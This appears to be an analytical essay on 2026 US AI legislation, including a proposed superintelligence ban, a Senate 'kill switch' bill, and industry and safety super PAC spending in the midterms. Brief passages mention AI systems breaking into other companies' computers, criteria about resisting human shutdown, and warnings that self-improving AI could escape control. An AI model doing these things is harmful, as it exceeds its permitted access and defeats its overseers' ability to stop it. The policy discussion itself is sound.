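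The ban's supporters include Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. In 2024 he signed the joint letter against SB 1047, a far milder measure. His change of position is better evidence of a shift in the Overton window than a new member's support would be, because he has the same kind of constituents and now backs something he would surely have called extreme two years earlier. It doesn't show whether campaigners or developments in AI changed his mind.

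Opponents may find the ban's wording easy to attack. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computers without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Today's systems already help with AI research, and some have broken into other companies' computers. If meeting one or two of the criteria were enough, the bill could ban models that already exist.

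Having a sponsor from each party is also a weak test of bipartisan support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed House committees during the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that one committee advanced a bill to put the government's AI testing office into law. Until the whole House votes, members can praise such bills without consequence, and party leaders needn't tell anyone how to vote.

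### A senator asks for a kill switch

The Senate came closest to voting on one of these bills on 16 September 2026, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his Emergency Button Act. This procedure skips the usual debate, and a single senator can stop it by objecting. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He thought the bill's requirement might reach far beyond the most dangerous systems, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul's objection alone stopped the bill, without a vote, although headlines said that the Senate had blocked it.

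Bill Gates, who had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a decade earlier, objected on different grounds, telling NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He said talk of kill switches shows how little some people understand the technology, and he would rather make monitoring compulsory. Lieu replies that AI has begun to take actions as well as answer questions, so a way to stop it should exist before anyone needs one.

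Kennedy warned his colleagues that a system able to improve itself might in the worst case escape human control. A similar claim had drawn laughter in the White House press room in 2023. Paul took Kennedy's warning seriously even while objecting, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The two conservative Republicans disagreed about whether to legislate now or study first, but neither ridiculed the other. Judged by whether colleagues argue with a warning or dismiss it, the Overton window in the Senate had clearly widened. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably did more to widen it than any campaign, since several of these bills followed within weeks.

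So far, the division within the Republican Party has mattered more to AI legislation than the division between the parties. Some Republicans distrust technology companies or want states to protect children and workers, while others, including the president for most of his term, want AI to develop quickly with few rules. Three disputes among Republicans each decided what happened to a measure: Blackburn against Cruz, the White House against Fiefia, and Paul against Kennedy. Democrats have also disagreed among themselves, over SB 1047 and the June draft.

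### The president's signals

Trump's opinion matters because Republican voters and legislators who know little about AI may follow it. He had revoked President Biden's order on his first day in office, but he made his view clearest on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Trump claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself, and said efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026)). He also said he didn't want to give up America's lead over China (WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026)).

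On its own, this would show a loyal Republican which side to take. But Kennedy asked the Senate for his kill switch two days later, so at least one Republican senator felt free to ignore the signal. Paul's objection isn't good evidence that others followed it, because he has opposed new federal rules throughout his career and has often defied Trump.

On 29 September Trump sent a different signal by signing an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. It provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Republican legislators could conclude that the companies are taking care of the problem and a law is unnecessary. But the accord also makes it easier for them to vote for compulsory audits,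 because Trump has publicly accepted that outsiders should review AI systems.

Trump has complicated matters further by renaming AI "super intelligence", or SI. He insists that the government use this as the official term, according to the Czech news site Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*. The federal testing office has accordingly changed its name for the second time since Biden left office, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). In the week of the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", by which he seems to have meant data centres, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings, in a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*.

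Safety advocates use the same word, "superintelligence", for the machine that many of them want to ban. A Trump supporter who hears of a "ban on superintelligence" may now take it as a ban on chatbots and data centres and a rejection of the president's slogan. This is nearly the reverse of what Holly Elmore feared, which was that Trump would adopt the campaigners' demand and drive his opponents to the other side. He has instead adopted their name for the danger and applied it to something he favours. Answers to poll questions about "superintelligence" may now partly measure what people think of Trump.

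### A Democratic Congress

The November election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. But within a week of the vote, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working on them with Democrats, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He had by then given two opposite answers on guardrails in eight weeks, which may be one reason Republicans in Congress remain divided. More of them may follow him if he settles on one answer.

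Congress does not appear to have held a floor vote on AI safety between the election and early December. It did vote on a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, including those that supply data centres. The bill passed the Senate 62 to 33, and 46 House Democrats joined most Republicans to send it to Trump, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*. Most House Democrats, including their leader Hakeem Jeffries, opposed it. The vote was about energy and the environment, so a Democrat who supported the bill might still want strict rules for AI models.

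Members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It has more than two dozen members, and Moran is one of its three co-chairs. But the agreement behind the FRONTIER Act has begun to weaken. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be open about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Those duties are the core of California's and New York's laws and of Fiefia's bill, so a safety advocate might reasonably have preferred no federal law.

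On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Her new version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would please most critics of the June draft, but many Republicans and companies wanted a federal law to create a single set of rules, which a floor would not do. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which lawyers could dispute for years.

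Trahan can now get a bill through the House with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate she would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate, and Kennedy and Hawley have already sponsored AI bills. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

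## Industry money, charges of self-interest and the 2026 midterms

Dozens of the members who will vote on Trahan's bill received campaign help from people who build or invest in AI. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections, so a voter could easily mistake the argument over safety for a quarrel between two companies.

### Who profits from a safety law

A safety law can help a large company even if it costs that company money, because the cost takes a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. Suppose safety plans and audits cost every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million. The large company might welcome the law if it drove the small one out of the market. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage like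 this.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported California's SB 53, which exempts firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

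The exemption deals with most of the accusation, since the $20 million company in the example would pay nothing, but it doesn't protect a challenger that has just grown big enough to compete with Anthropic. Safety rules can also burden large companies unequally. A developer that lets anyone download its models will have more trouble showing that it can control their use than one that keeps its models on its own servers.

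Opponents of the AI industry make the reverse accusation. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Action, a group that advocates strong AI regulation, told Common Dreams that the billionaires who control the technology are "only interested in accruing more money and power for themselves". The industry replies that it is defending the country's lead in AI. Zac Moffatt, who helps run the super PAC network Leading the Future, spoke of "embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies" in a statement to the Daily Caller News Foundation for its article *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. His network wants one national set of rules to replace many state ones. That would spare small companies some trouble, but it would also suit the network's largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI as well as in start-ups.

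A legislator who has no time to check a claim can reasonably give it less weight when the speaker has a financial interest in it, even though that interest doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic's warnings that its rivals are careless deserve more skepticism than its support for outside audits of its own models, because it has more to gain from the warnings. Its support for audits is therefore better evidence of sincerity, although the company may expect to pass them more easily than its competitors would.

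Even sincere advocates may be suspected of seeking power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), then at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and recruit students. Ngo thinks this behaviour makes the field's motives hard for outsiders to judge. He thinks people protect themselves by asking who would gain power if a policy passed, even when the arguments for it are good, and that they are suspicious of AI companies for the same reason.

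Ngo recommends work that people are less likely to mistake for a grab for power, such as informing the public. He also suggests putting decision-makers' competence ahead of whether they already worry about AI, since the evidence of danger will reach competent people anyway. A later commenter on the essay thought this advice underestimated American politics, arguing that any issue that becomes important to voters will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system. On this view, advocates must accept some polarisation to get enough attention to pass laws. The trade-off may be real, but attention doesn't automatically increase polarisation. The party gap over whether government has done too little held steady in the first half of 2026, while AI was constantly in the news.

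### Two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) describes how such a group raises a very large fund, spends heavily against candidates who want rules it opposes, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. It needs to defeat only a few candidates, because the others can see that the same could happen to them.

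The network's main committee had received about $125.8 million by 29 October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), which cites federal election filings. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. On these figures, the five donors supplied more than 99% of the money.

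Public First started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and spend more of its other money on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was the non-profit's only disclosed donor. The law doesn't require the group to name any others, so the public can't know how many there are.

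Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's findings.

The table compares the two networks. Details of their structure and aims come mainly from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

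| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main aim | One national framework for AI | Openness from developers, limits on chip exports, no override of state laws |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
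| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Sledge counted much less spending, about $59 million for both networks together up to 26 October, but he included only what they reported spending directly on candidates. The larger totals probably also cover advertising by the non-profits and gifts to other committees, and Public First supplied its own figure. Each network spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

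Much of the advertising was about subjects other than AI. ArcaMax quotes one advertisement that repeated Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. A network can earn a legislator's gratitude without persuading voters of anything about AI, so a victory for one of its candidates is very little evidence of what voters think of AI.

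### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner can expect to go to Congress. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

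Some of the network's advertisements attacked Bores over his former employer, the software company Palantir, and its work for the immigration authorities. The complaint was odd because the network's backers included Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders (The Texas Tribune, 2026). But it was shrewd in a Democratic primary, where an attack on AI regulation might have helped Bores.

Leading the Future spent roughly $8.2 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent roughly $13.2 million supporting him, according to HR NEWS. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, 11%.

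Leading the Future could claim success when Bores lost by about four points, but Lasher had other advantages. Governor Kathy Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman all endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his campaign. In total, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, somewhat more than Public First spent on the other side. Nobody can say whether Bores would have done better or worse if neither AI network had spent money on the race. Some observers thought the attacks helped him, because he could campaign as the man the AI industry feared. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

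The network also gained little on policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep the RAISE Act's author out of Congress, but the colleague who won instead had not opposed the law. No Democrat in the Assembly had voted against it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the other side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion", but the author's defeat meant they couldn't.

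The money may have been more effective as a warning to other politicians. If so, it didn't deter everyone, since members of both parties sponsored bills on dangerous AI that summer. But the legislators most likely to heed the warning are those who considered speaking up and then decided not to, and there is no record of those decisions.

### Little money for close races

The Intercept published Sledge's analysis on 29 October 2026, five days before the election. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems "that no one asked for".

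The 5% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because both groups had already spent so much on primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections and Public First $1.1 million. Even if they had put all of that into contested races, the share would have been only about 14%. Leading the Future's choice of races that autumn is more revealing. It put only 31% of its $7.4 million into competitive ones, although the network still had $34 million in cash.

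Sledge's explanation is that the industry saw how unpopular it had become. This fits with Brockman backing out of giving another $25 million in September. But a lobby can also gain friends in Congress by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Leading the Future said that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. It had some reason to think so, since *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) found in April that industry groups had won nearly all the races they had entered. Public First, which had no wish to defend data centres, also stayed out of most general elections.

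### What voters think of AI money

Before the election, Data for Progress, a left-wing polling firm, and Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, Common Dreams reported. Both groups had an interest in finding that AI money is unpopular. About 85% of respondents were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms. About 72% said the same of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), whose spending had become a bitter issue among Democrats. Roughly three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives.

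People say such things more readily than they act on them, and most voters never learn who paid for an advertisement. The wording is also awkward for safety advocates, because it covers Amodei's money as well as Brockman's. Some critics on the left already do not distinguish between the two. The Nation (2026) complained that money from AI, cryptocurrency and AIPAC was defeating progressives in Democratic primaries. One of Public First's committees spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina against a progressive challenger. The challenger's supporters probably cared little that the donors favoured safety rules.

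In the same poll, 59% of Republicans in Iowa, 60% in Michigan and 54% in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity, compared with 65%, 61% and 60% of all respondents. "Could eventually" is easy to agree with, and the Ohio majority is within the margin of error if only about 400 Republicans answered there. Even so, Republicans were within six points of all respondents in each state on existential risk, the part of the debate that sounds most extreme, in a poll whose sponsor was openly hostile to the industry.

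### Election night

The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in the general election was Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had taken her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees, one in the network and one closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million on her. A pro-Democratic group then ran an advertisement telling voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each.

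Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Brad Carson, one of the network's founders, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's. Neither success rate measures what the money achieved, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, and several of the Republicans Public First supported lost in a very good year for Democrats. Measuring the effect of either network's money would require comparing its candidates with similar candidates in similar districts who received none.

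Politicians and campaigners soon explained the result in ways that suited them. Climate Power, an environmental group, said that an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in the most competitive places, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor hanging around" the neck of Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, who went on to lose. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI and for the rising price of energy.

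The figure campaigners quote most comes from NBC News' exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Other reports describe this combined 56% as voters who cared about "AI and data centers", which makes the result sound more relevant to AI safety. These voters reportedly chose Democrats by 65% to 33%.

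That doesn't show that AI changed any votes. Out of every 100 voters, about 36 called the subject important and voted Democratic. The poll results would be the same if all 36 had chosen the Democrats a year earlier because of grocery prices and also told the interviewer that data centres mattered to them. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported from the same poll that Democrats had the advantage on almost every issue except immigration, so people who cared about nearly any issue would have leaned towards them. Democratic candidates had also spent months attacking data centres, and some of their supporters probably learned from them that the subject was important. Those voters' support for the party would then have led to their concern, rather than the reverse.

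CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that most people who opposed a new data centre in their community had voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. Many voters evidently disliked data centres without switching parties over them. CBS News attributed the Democratic victory chiefly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump.

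*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, makes a stronger argument that the issue mattered. In August the researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and how they meant to vote. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and they still leaned Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain the pattern. However, someone who had grown tired of Trump might turn against data centres because he praised them, and would also be more likely to vote Democratic. To separate the effect of data centres from the effect of disillusionment with Trump, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after their local candidates began to campaign on the subject.

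The results were much clearer when voters decided the question directly. They approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres or related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, where Build American AI had spent about $2.5 million on television advertisements about the jobs data centres bring. But when the researchers asked opponents for their reasons in August, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI or its makers, so people seldom vote against data centres because they fear losing control of AI.

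The election may still have made AI a more partisan issue. According to a Newsweek count reported in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republican candidates and $11 million on Democrats, while groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes, mostly Republican, over the election cycle. Democrats have noticed, and Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", while Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas.

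If Democrats attack AI companies as Republican donors, Republican voters may start to defend the companies, whatever they think of the technology, and the industry could become a partisan issue. This hasn't happened yet with data centres. In the August survey 52% of Republicans opposed having one nearby, and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, stopped issuing permits for new ones before he lost to a Democrat who wanted to go further.

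### More money to come

Both sides expect to spend more in 2028. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht predicts that many employees of AI companies will become very rich when their companies go public, and that those who worry about safety will put some of the money into politics. He fears that this spending will provoke more opposition than it overcomes.

Leicht argues that few organisations are ready to receive the money. When a handful of similar groups represent AI safety, opponents know whom to attack and can raise funds to do it. Once one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to oppose that candidate, if only to deny its rival a success. Leicht thinks a fraction of the money is enough to cancel out a campaign, so extra spending mostly enriches consultants and raises advertising prices. He cites the Bores race, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests because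 Lasher was the favourite from the start. He also reports that congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates now avoid the subject.

Leicht sees a second drawback to a narrow field. When Trahan and Obernolte offered federal safety rules in June in exchange for limits on state laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that the campaign ignored what the draft would have done for safety. He worries that other politicians who care about dangerous AI but disagree with the safety groups about copyright or privacy will decide it is wiser to keep quiet.

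He proposes "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". One might speak to conservatives who worry about national security, another to moderates who like technology, and a third to left-wing populists who want nothing to do with AI companies. The PACs would sometimes fight one another, which he thinks is healthy because nobody yet knows which policy or message is best. A federal law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and senators from very different states would each need a reason to support it that their own voters accept. He says donors should commit early because a new group needs time to earn a reputation in Washington and hire experienced people.

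Leicht considers the case for concentrating the money instead. Its supporters say that Democrats will write the rules for technology and that no Democrat can win a majority against labour unions and child safety groups, so donors should support the one coalition that includes those groups. He answers that money is most useful for making a position respectable enough for a politician to hold. After that, it mainly buys advertisements in elections that are very hard to swing. He concedes that a plan for spending rich people's money more effectively may strike readers as undemocratic, but says the money will arrive whether they like it or not.

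The plan is open to attack if employees of Anthropic pay for a conservative group, a moderate group and a populist group. Opponents can publish the list of donors and say that one company has bought every side, which is the charge Sacks made, on a larger scale. Leicht hopes that real disagreements between the groups would make that charge less believable, but his earlier warning about astroturfing suggests otherwise. He argued then that politicians learn little from public concern once they discover who organised it. Separate groups would be more convincing if they also had separate donors, ideally many small ones.

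The existing safety groups can also cite events since July in their defence. They rejected the June draft partly because they expected a better offer later, and Trahan's November proposal of a federal floor is much closer to what they wanted. She proposed it despite the advertisements, though she may have to go ahead without the Republican who made the first draft bipartisan.
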